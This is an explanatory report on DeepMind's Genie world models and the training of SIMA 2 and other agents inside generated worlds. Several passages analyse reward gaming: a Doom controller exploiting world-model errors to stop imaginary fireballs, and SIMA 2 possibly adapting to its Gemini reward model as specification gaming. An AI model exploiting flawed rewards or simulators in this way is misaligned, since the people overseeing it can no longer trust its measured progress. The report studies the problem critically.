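- Written text is often legible only if it appears in the description of the world.
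- A session lasts a few minutes, not hours.

At first, DeepMind gave access only to a small group of academics and creators. On 29 January 2026, it opened a web application called Project Genie to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Users describe a world and a character, see a preview picture that they can edit, and then enter the scene. They can also modify other people's worlds.

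The public version did less than the one DeepMind had announced. It stopped after 60 seconds and left out the text events. Rivas and colleagues warned that worlds might not follow the prompt or real physics, and that characters could be slow to respond or hard to control. Google raised the limit to three minutes in November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that the same update added real-time events and a way to chain worlds together.

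### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the current version on 27 October 2026 in *Genie 4* (2026). This version generates sound, including speech, with the picture, and simulates people and physical events more realistically. Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, said in an interview that one model predicts the sound and the picture jointly, according to *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A system that added sound to finished video would need a second model to infer what had caused each event.

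The larger change is that Genie now works with two kinds of Gemini model. Gemini Omni helps make the world look and behave like the real one, while Gemini 3.8 Flash plans events. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how Flash breaks a complex request into smaller steps, checks the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the remaining steps if the user asks for something else.

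The Chinese article gives the example of a fire on a kitchen stove, which should produce smoke, then set off the sprinklers and make the people in the room react. A model that predicts only the next fraction of a second can draw each event but may not produce them in a sensible order. The research team combines a language model with a diffusion model and calls the result a hybrid world model. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, describes this as part of a wider trend of pairing a fast generator with a slower model that reasons.

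DeepMind has also tried the arrangement in robotics. In an example on its *Genie 4* page, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. The captions describe what should happen next, so the video can show what a successful attempt might look like, but it doesn't show that a real robot could carry out the plan.

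Whether worlds now last longer is less clear. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3. That comparison fits the 60-second cap in Project Genie at the time, but not the few minutes that DeepMind had announced for Genie 3 in 2025. According to DeepMind's page, continuous interaction with Genie 4 lasts only about a minute. Genie 4 is more realistic and easier to direct than Genie 3, but on these figures its sessions do not last longer and may well be shorter.

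The page also acknowledges that objects and details can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex text-prompted changes, or when the player moves around. Accurate sound is still a research problem. Genie 3's limits with other agents, real places and written text remain. The page no longer lists the limited range of actions, though DeepMind doesn't claim to have solved it.

At launch, only trusted testers could use Genie 4. Eligible AI Ultra subscribers got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), and developers got it a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Some months before Genie 4 appeared, Parker-Holder's team described world models as still at an early stage, comparable to language models in 2021 (heise, *Like 2021 with LLMs*).

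### An "unlimited curriculum"

DeepMind says Genie's main purpose is to train other AI systems. The Genie 2 announcement described a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds", and Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote of an "unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments", which they consider a key stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence. Ball and Spencer used almost the same words in their conference talk *Genie 3*. Parker-Holder argues in *Ask a Techspert* that letting an agent practise in the real world would be dangerous and costly.

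Genie also has uses in education and entertainment. Parker-Holder imagines a teacher taking a class through ancient Rome, or someone experiencing a firefighter's work without the danger. Game designers have used Genie to explore ideas, and film-makers want to try out settings with it. A person in such a world can decide what to do and whether it was worthwhile, so the model only has to keep the experience convincing.

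An agent needs different things from a world than a human player does. Sound adds much to a game but is no use to an agent that receives only images. The length of a session matters more, although the current limits still allow useful practice. An episode in XLand lasted two minutes, which can be enough time to find a particular object but not to build a house in a game like Minecraft. Genie's difficulty in simulating several independent agents is more serious, because much of the variety in XLand came from other players, and self-play depends on having a capable opponent.

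Generated worlds also complicate the methods for choosing tasks. PAIRED compares two agents on the same level, and level replay returns an agent to a level it has already played. Both assume the level stays the same. A prompt fixes the opening view of a Genie world, but the model generates the rest during play. Two agents that start from the same picture and open the same door may find different rooms behind it, so a difference in their scores may come from the rooms rather than the agents.

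Genie is described as a source of "unlimited" worlds, but it doesn't provide the tasks, their order or a way to score the results. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and simulates only the consequences of the agent's actions. In XLand, the program tracked the position of every sphere, so it could award points exactly. In a Genie world, something else has to propose the task and judge from the images whether the agent has done it.

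## What has SIMA learned inside generated worlds?

SIMA is a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. In 2025 its second version, SIMA 2, practised in worlds that Genie 3 generated. It got better at finding its way to named objects, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and some of the improvement carried over to quite different scenery. A Gemini model scored the practice, and DeepMind used the same kind of score to report the improvement, so its true size is uncertain.

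### SIMA 1 and SIMA 2

The first version of SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), from 2024, learned more than 600 skills in commercial video games, such as turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a map, according to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor. It turned a short instruction and the current picture directly into key presses. It had learned language only from people's notes on recorded gameplay, which limited its vocabulary, and it couldn't write replies. When Genie 3 appeared in August 2025, Google tested SIMA in a generated world by giving it goals to reach by moving around, as TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reported.

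DeepMind announced SIMA 2 on 13 November 2025 and published the details in December in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). The new agent is Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models, with extra training on gameplay. It receives 720p video frames, the user's instruction, and its own earlier reasoning and replies, but no data from inside the game, such as the positions of objects. It produces text in a fixed format, which a program translates into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 different keys. It can also write to the user or reason in words before it acts.

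Gemini's knowledge lets the agent follow instructions absent from its gameplay data. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that the user meant the red one and walked there. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it chops down a tree when sent axe and tree emojis.

### Human play, bridge data and reinforcement learning

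Most of the training data came from people playing seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a "setter" who watched the screen and gave instructions and a "solver" who carried them out. The pairs produced cleaner data because each instruction caused the action that followed, whereas a description written later may not match what the player intended. The SIMA Team cut the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each and trained Gemini to reproduce the players' actions. It mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve the model's existing abilities.

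People don't write down their reasoning as they play, so these recordings couldn't teach the agent to think or talk while acting. To teach this, the SIMA Team made "bridge data" by having Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to a fairly small number of good recordings. The additions had to match what the player could see at the time. Some examples include moments after a task ends when the player does nothing, so that the agent learns to stop.

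The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction, and an ordinary program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. Most of the tasks came from people who explored a game and suggested things to do nearby. The SIMA Team then removed tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed, whereas XLand's filter had adapted to its agent's changing ability. Up to this point, SIMA 2 did not have a self-generated curriculum, because people had chosen what it practised.

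### Scores against people and untuned Gemini

Commercial games rarely give access to their internal data, so many of the tests detect success by reading on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected an item. Where no program could detect success, five people judged each video. The new tests are stricter than those for SIMA 1. Some require the message to stay on screen for several seconds, or the agent to stop acting once it has finished, which makes accidental success less likely.

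SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games it had trained on, at about 65 per cent against 31 per cent according to Particle News. The SIMA Team also tested experienced players of each game, and SIMA 2 came close to their success rate. However, some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because of a moment's inattention, equipment delays or difficult controls. They did better without the limits, so the comparison makes SIMA 2 look somewhat closer to human performance than it is.

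The agent came closest to human performance at interacting with things and moving objects, and was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. A player hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually has to creep up from downwind and strike quickly, and has to make split-second decisions during the chase if the deer runs.

Gemini could do almost none of this without training on gameplay. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the programmatic tests and Pro on 7.0 per cent, despite considerable work on their prompts. The SIMA Team concluded that learning from text and pictures had not taught the models to act in a world. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and pointed out that earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. He said in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train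 agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode".

The SIMA Team gave the agent three standard tests of programming, mathematics and science, and found that the extra training had lowered its scores relative to the original Gemini model.

| Test | Change after training on recorded play | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
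| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The changes are relative to the original score. If a model had solved 60 per cent of the mathematics problems, a loss of 15.4 per cent would leave it with about 51 per cent. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, which is fair compared with other projects, where training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation. But losing a fifth of the score on science questions is noticeable, and it matters for an agent that is supposed to keep learning, because further training on gameplay might erode more of the knowledge it relies on.

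### Games it had never played

The SIMA Team kept two games out of training to test whether the skills would transfer. One was ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, where the team used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo set, each with 15 different starting worlds. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26 at least some of the time.

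SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before it was tested on it, but Gemini had already learned a great deal about the game from the internet. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use such knowledge. ASKA is a harder test of generalisation because it came out only in June 2024, in an early version, and people have written far less about it.

For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games before, but never Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, with written instructions on the controls, they succeeded on about 19 per cent of the sampled tasks in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA. The SIMA Team thinks the agent is approaching this level but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

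The comparison also had to rely on first attempts, because people learned the mechanics and layout of a game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has no comparable way of learning as it plays. AdA could remember what it learned from a few attempts, but SIMA 2 has a short memory because it has to respond quickly. It needs more training to become good at a new game.

The short memory also makes long tasks difficult. The SIMA Team partly solved this by using a larger model, Gemini Pro, to direct SIMA 2. Every so often, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instruction and wrote a summary to use next time. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a complicated diagram. Genie 4 later used a similar division of labour.

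### The self-improvement loop

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world without recordings of human play. Two further Gemini models do the work that people and checking programs did in the earlier training. The task setter proposes what to practise, and the reward model judges the attempts. The loop works as follows:

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the world and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
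2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. The reward model watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience, and the next generation of the agent trains on it.
5. The task setter can then concentrate on skills that still get low scores.

The reward model uses a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. Unnecessary actions lower the score. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of paired attempts.

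The task setter serves the same purpose as regret in PAIRED, but a language model judges what is achievable instead of a second agent. Hughes and colleagues had proposed a similar role for foundation models. The task setter also avoids a difficulty with generated worlds, because it doesn't need two agents to face exactly the same level. Stooke and colleagues had measured how much their filter contributed to XLand by removing it, but the SIMA experiments don't compare the task setter with a simpler way of choosing tasks, so how much its choices matter is unknown.

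The announcement's claim that the agent improves independently of human demonstrations and intervention is true only of the data collected inside the loop. Before entering the loop, the agent had learned to move, use menus and handle tools mostly from recordings of people. People also tuned the rubric and wrote the prompts that steer the task setter. The results therefore show that a trained agent can extend its skills through practice, but not that it could have acquired the basic skills that way.

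The SIMA Team reported three experiments, which used different parts of the loop:

| Experiment | Source of the tasks | Measure of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | People | Score from the reward model | Under a quarter of tasks passed at first, all of them later |
| ASKA, full loop | Gemini task setter | Progress in the game under a person's instructions | Agent built a shelter within an hour |
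| Genie 3 | Fixed sets for training and testing | Score from the reward model | Gains on nearly all training tasks and most test tasks |

### Practice in ASKA

The tasks in the fixed set included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the menu of the workshop hut. Because the tasks stayed the same, the SIMA Team could compare successive generations of the agent. The average score rose steadily and eventually passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. Recordings show later generations recognising a rain collector and putting out a campfire, which the first generation had not learned to do.

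The SIMA Team tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the result is little evidence of how well it would do on others. The scores are also a weak basis for comparing the agent with people, because it had trained to do well by the rubric while they had been playing a game. A player who completes a task may still lose points for unnecessary actions, such as stopping to look around.

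A more serious concern is that the reward model supplied both the training signal and the measure of progress. Suppose it often gives 60 points to an agent that walks up to a campfire without putting it out. Training would then encourage the agent to stand beside campfires, and its measured progress would look the same as if it had learned to put them out. The reward model's agreement with human preferences is some protection, but the SIMA Team checked it on a small collection of existing attempts, and training tends to produce behaviour that such a collection doesn't contain. The scores probably reflect a mixture of real learning and adaptation to the reward model, which is a mild form of specification gaming.

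A separate model evaluates SIMA 2's performance, although The Decoder writes that SIMA 2 evaluates its own. Because the two models belong to the same family, they may make some of the same errors, such as mistaking one of ASKA's buildings for another.

DeepMind had already compared SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 using programs that read the text on ASKA's screen, a measure independent of the reward model. Reporting the successive generations' results on those tests would have shown how much of the gain was real, but the SIMA Team gave the reward model's scores instead.

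The second experiment comes closer to such a check. This time the task setter chose tasks as the agent played. It was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance in the game, such as gathering materials, crafting, using menus and building. ASKA's crafting menu is quite different from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 couldn't use it at first. The task setter kept setting tasks that used the menu until the agent learned how.

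Afterwards, a person started a new game and instructed the agent step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player must collect materials and make tools to unlock more advanced things. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This result doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring, because the game lets a player build a shelter only with the right materials and tools. The agent must therefore have learned a series of skills that work in the game.

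It is only a partial check, however. The person decided what to do next, so the test measured whether the agent could carry out a plan, not whether it could make one. The instructor's choices may also have affected how far each agent got. One milestone also does not show how reliable the separate skills are, or whether the agent kept its skills in other games while it practised in this one.

The experiment was also less open-ended than the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. The task setter could choose among tasks, but people had decided that the aim was to advance in the game. The SIMA Team writes that such an agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly. It would need new worlds to do so, because it would eventually run out of new things to build in ASKA, as POET's robots would run out of obstacles.

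### Practice in Genie 3

The SIMA Team first tested SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds without training it there. The agent had trained only in games and research environments, but it could walk to points of interest in photorealistic towns and landscapes. This suggests that it had not become dependent on the look of video games, though the SIMA Team reports only examples, not a success rate.

For the self-improvement experiment, the SIMA Team divided a collection of Genie 3 worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks in both groups were about navigation. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, the reward model scored videos of its attempts, and the agent trained on the results. Its scores then rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the natural tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, without having practised in any natural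 scene.

The experiment shows broad improvement, but the point gains alone don't show how many more tasks the agent can complete. A 25-point gain from 30 to 55 takes the agent from failure to success, while the same gain from 60 to 85 means it had already succeeded and now does so more directly or more convincingly.

The results in natural scenes are the strongest evidence, because an agent that had only memorised the training streets would not have improved in a forest. So practice in some generated worlds can help in others that look quite different, which is the main thing to establish about a generator of training environments. But the same reward model scored both groups, so the test doesn't rule out overfitting to that model. If the agent had learned a habit that the model scores too highly, such as walking confidently towards the nearest large object, it would have taken that habit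 into the forest as well.

Independent measurement is also harder here than in ASKA, because Genie has no menus or messages for a program to read and no record of where the lollipop is. People could judge the videos, as five raters did for some of SIMA 2's earlier tests. A stronger check is to test the agent outside the generator. In *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), a robotics paper from researchers outside DeepMind, reinforcement learning in generated worlds raised the success rate from 9.7 to 79.8 per cent in simulation and from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent on real robots. Those worlds are explicit three-dimensional scenes in a physics simulator that track each object's size, position and state, so the result doesn't show that worlds made of generated video would work as well. SIMA's experiment has no equivalent of the real-robot test, whose result neither the generator nor a learned judge can influence.

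Unsurprisingly, SIMA 2 learned mainly to navigate in Genie 3's worlds, where a task such as walking to a red mushroom fits within the short sessions and limited range of actions. Building a shelter requires a record of what the agent has collected and which tools it owns, and ASKA, a conventional game, keeps that record exactly. The agent therefore learned its most complicated skills in ASKA, even though Genie offers far more varied scenery.

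Jeff Clune was a member of the SIMA Team, and the paper presents the experiment as a first preliminary example of the kind of learning he had proposed in 2019. It also says that Genie has achieved the universal world model that such learning needs. That claim is too strong, because a Darwin Complete format, in Clune's sense, would also include games with several capable opponents, worlds with their own rules, and tasks that take hours, none of which Genie 3 could simulate reliably. Calling the experiment a preliminary example is accurate, because an agent did learn from a reward model's scores in worlds that no programmer had built.

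The Genie 3 experiment also left out the part of the loop that matters most for open-endedness. The worlds were new but the sets of tasks were fixed, so the system didn't have to decide which world to generate next or what the agent should try to do there. In the full loop in ASKA, Gemini chose the tasks, but the world stayed the same. The SIMA Team has not reported an experiment in which a system chose both the worlds and the tasks and kept choosing as the agent improved, as POET did with its much simpler courses.

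### After SIMA 2

DeepMind gave only a small group of academics and game developers access to SIMA 2. Frederic Besse, a senior research engineer, told journalists that the ultimate aim is agents that can control robots in the real world (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Togelius was open-minded about this but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

Genie 4 has not yet produced new results for SIMA. On its web page, Hadsell and colleagues include worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills among future applications, along with film-making and interactive learning, but give no figures. Genie 4's short sessions would allow navigation tasks like those of 2025 but not much longer ones.

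DeepMind's published work with agents in 2026 relies more on general Gemini models, which often act by writing code. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Gemini 4 Argon learned to make Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, throw drink cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Argon first built a working copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practiced on it. Argon thus made its own training environment, as Clune proposed, but as a program with exact positions and forces rather than video. Rao also lists closed-loop steering of video world models, in which Argon adjusts its commands in response to the generated video, and repeated self-improvement on real robots.

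In October 2026, four Argon agents finished Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, the one goal they had been given, in a newly generated world on the Easy setting (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). A player who starts with nothing has to make tools, gather rare items in a dangerous second dimension, find an underground stronghold and enter a third dimension, where ten crystals keep healing the dragon. The agents had no assigned roles and divided the work through the game's chat and a shared memory. They wrote and corrected 2,783 programs to control their characters.

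The agents had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after 13 and a half hours. They took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times, or about 22 times an hour. The researchers could have stopped the run but never intervened. To the researchers' knowledge, no AI agents had completed the game from start to finish on their own before.

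SIMA 2 had completed about half of a set of short Minecraft tasks a year earlier, but the two results measure different abilities. SIMA 2 had to recognise a tree on screen and move the mouse to it in real time. The Argon agents used Mineflayer, an open-source programming library for Minecraft bots, so they could control their characters with code instead of working from pixels with a keyboard and mouse. They kept to a plan for more than a day, through thousands of interdependent steps, and SIMA 2 was weakest at this kind of long task. The finding that untuned Gemini models can hardly act in a game therefore applies to 2025 models using a keyboard and mouse, not to a stronger model that can write programs.

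Roberta Raileanu, who leads the Open-Endedness Team, is one of the paper's three authors, but the run was not an experiment in open-ended learning, because people set the goal and the game fixed most of the steps towards it. The run's method also can't simply replace SIMA's in generated worlds. Mineflayer works because other programs can communicate with Minecraft. A Genie world has no such interface, only pictures and a set of controls, so an agent practising there still has to learn to see and move.

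## Can a generated world be trusted as a training ground?

SIMA 2 got better at navigating Genie 3's worlds, but a Gemini model scored its attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the practice would help elsewhere. A world model only approximates an environment, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. If the approximation is wrong somewhere, an agent may learn to exploit the error and then fail in the real environment.

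### Extinguishing imaginary fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem in *World Models* with a scenario from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

The system had three parts. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, trained on 10,000 games of random play, used the player's action to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The third part, a controller with only 1,088 parameters, chose the actions. An evolutionary algorithm trained the controller using only the second network's predictions.

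In early experiments, the controller moved in a way that stopped the imaginary monsters from shooting at all in some games. In others, it moved so that fireballs went out as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The predictor had learned from a limited set of games, and the controller found situations where the predictor was wrong. The controller also received the predictor's internal state, which made these weaknesses easier to find.

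Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the learned game more random. The predictor gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
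| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the learned game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and a trick that relied on one error no longer worked reliably, so the controller had to learn to dodge. With still more randomness, the game became too hard to learn from.

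Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only because they could test agents in the real game. A temperature of 0.10 looks best judging only by scores in the learned game. A Genie world invented from a written description has no real counterpart, so nobody can run the same check on it.

### How small errors add up

Long Genie sessions are difficult because errors carry over from frame to frame. Suppose each frame has a small, independent chance p of introducing an error that matters for the task, such as a door that moves. The chance that n frames in a row contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to invented error rates at Genie's 24 frames a second.

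| Chance of no serious error (illustration) | 1 error in 1,000 frames | 1 error in 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | 98% | 99.8% |
| After 10 seconds | 79% | 98% |
| After 1 minute | 24% | 87% |
| After 10 minutes | less than 0.001% | 24% |

If errors were independent, a model that made them a tenth as often could run ten times as long with the same reliability. In practice, a wrong frame can take the model further from anything in its training videos, which makes the next error more likely. Many errors also do no harm, because the agent never encounters them.

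### Learning to find diamonds from recordings

The best evidence that training in a learned world can work comes from other DeepMind researchers. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds without any human data, but it learned by playing the real game for about 1,400 hours. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their key presses, mouse movements and a log of in-game events.

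An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, and has to make a series of better and better tools on the way. Dreamer 4's training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next frame from the frames and actions so far.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict, from the logged events, when a task was complete.
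3. The agent practised in sequences that the world model generated, and reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that led to better predicted outcomes.

Several features of the design limit the harm from prediction errors. Every imagined sequence starts from a moment in a real recording, before any errors have built up. When the sequence ends, part of the network estimates the reward still to come, so the sequence doesn't have to cover the whole task. The world model also works from slightly corrupted versions of earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Finally, training penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitating human players, a constraint that Ha and Schmidhuber's controller didn't have.

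Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in the real game over 1,000 one-hour episodes. Every episode began in a random world with an empty inventory, and a fixed list of intermediate tasks guided the agent towards diamonds. The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent based on Gemma 3, an openly available Google model that understands text and images, learned from the same recordings by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. VPT, an older agent trained on about a hundred times as much video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

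The most directly relevant comparison for generated worlds is Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice. The practice made the agent faster and more reliable, and helped more with the harder items. The scores come from the real game, so the agent can't have earned them by exploiting the world model or a lenient judge.

The practice helped even though the world model was imperfect. A person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. Only five could be completed in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game".

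Dreamer 4 is weaker evidence for Genie than for learned worlds in general, because its world model imitated the same game in which the agent was later tested. The skills SIMA 2 learns in Genie's invented worlds must also work in places that Genie has never modelled. Hafner and colleagues write that models such as Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of object interactions, which makes them less useful for training agents. The team couldn't include Genie 3 in its comparison because the model offered only camera movement and a single "interact" button.

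### Robots and cars

For real robots, DeepMind has used generated video to test policies that are already trained, which is easier than training them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. Given the robot's planned movements and a picture of the scene, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would record.

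The team simulated eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The team then checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt the best policy's performance most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table least.

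The simulator also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors on it. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot made the same mistakes.

Accurate rankings don't show that the simulator would be safe to train in. If its errors lower every policy's score by a similar amount, the order stays correct. These policies had also learned from recordings of people operating real robots, so they had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's flaws, as they would if they were trained in it. For example, it simulates contact with small objects poorly, and in one case a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

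The leaders of the Genie 3 project accept part of this. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* reports that the host of the channel AI Explained asked them how agents could ever be fully reliable if they trained in worlds with inaccurate physics. They replied that such a world can't guarantee that an agent will perform correctly in reality, but an agent's failure there can reveal that it is unreliable. The Veo results suggest caution about those failures too, because the simulator predicted too many, and some must have come from errors in the simulator. A failure in simulation is therefore a reason to test the real robot, as the team did with the hand and the scissors.

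Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent company, uses a simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie to produce both camera images and lidar, which is laser measurements of distance. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other drivers. They can also replay a recorded journey with a different decision, for example to check whether the car could safely have driven on instead of giving way. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street, but Waymo gave no figures for how closely the simulated events match real ones.

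In May 2026, a few months after Waymo published these examples, it recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water on the road. In June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on fast roads. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) argues that the recalls don't simply show a defect in the world model. The problem is perception if a car misses a closure sign, or planning if it notices the closure but gives priority to avoiding another hazard. Still, the recalls show that a world model's ability to generate a flooded street doesn't guarantee that a car will handle a real one.

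EmbodiedGen V2 improved real robots by training them in generated worlds, but those worlds ran in a physics simulator. For worlds generated as video, the evidence from robots and cars so far supports using them for testing more than for training.

### Does the physics have to be right?

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested the physics of generated video directly. It had video models, including OpenAI's Sora, continue recordings of real physical events, then compared the results with what had happened. The models' physical accuracy was severely limited, and those that produced the most realistic-looking video were not the most accurate. These models are now old and their successors' videos look much better, but the result is a reason not to judge physics by appearance.

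Some tests from 2026 come closer to what agents need because they change something in the scene, as an agent does with every action. *CRONOS* (2026) tests counterfactual consistency, or whether a model's physics still holds when the situation is altered, and *PhysResponse* (2026) uses controlled interventions. A video model can do well at continuing ordinary scenes by producing a typical outcome, but an agent learns from the difference between the outcomes of two actions. If the model generates the same fall whether a cup is pushed gently or hard, the agent can't learn how hard to push.

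Hadsell and colleagues list "advanced physics" among Genie 4's features. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, objects that the launch videos show only that the physics looks plausible, which is a lower standard than accuracy. A watermelon that bursts convincingly in one video doesn't show that mass and momentum behave consistently across hundreds of variations, and DeepMind released no benchmark that compares Genie's predictions with measured movements. Viewers also noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who gained a helmet although the prompt specified none. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* argues more broadly that a convincing fake world doesn't prove that an AI system understands the real one.

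Popular AI does not conclude that Genie lacks an internal representation of space, because outsiders know too little about how it works. Whether Genie understands space matters less for training than it might seem, since robots already learn from conventional physics simulators, which have no understanding.

Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that a world model has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Their own model couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, but a controller trained in it could still dodge fireballs in the actual game. By the same reasoning, an agent learning to walk to a red mushroom needs the mushroom to stay where it is and the ground to pass by at a believable speed, but the shape of a distant tower doesn't matter.

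This is a good defence of Genie as a place to practise navigation, but it is harder to apply to open-ended learning. Someone has to know in advance which details a task depends on, and those details will keep changing if the system keeps inventing new tasks. The agent can also change which details matter. Whether a half-formed fireball could go out would have seemed irrelevant to dodging fireballs until the controller learned to put them out. It is therefore safest to test the agent regularly outside the generated world, as Hafner and colleagues did.

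### What an hour of experience costs

Developers pay about $6.05 for a minute of Genie 4's output, according to 凤凰网, or $363 an hour. Earlier agents needed a great deal of experience, and the table shows what the same amount would cost at this price.

| Training run | Experience | Cost at Genie 4's price (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4's predecessor in Minecraft | about 1,400 hours | about $0.5 million |
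| One agent in XLand's last generation | 200 billion steps, or about 7.4 million hours | about $2.7 billion |

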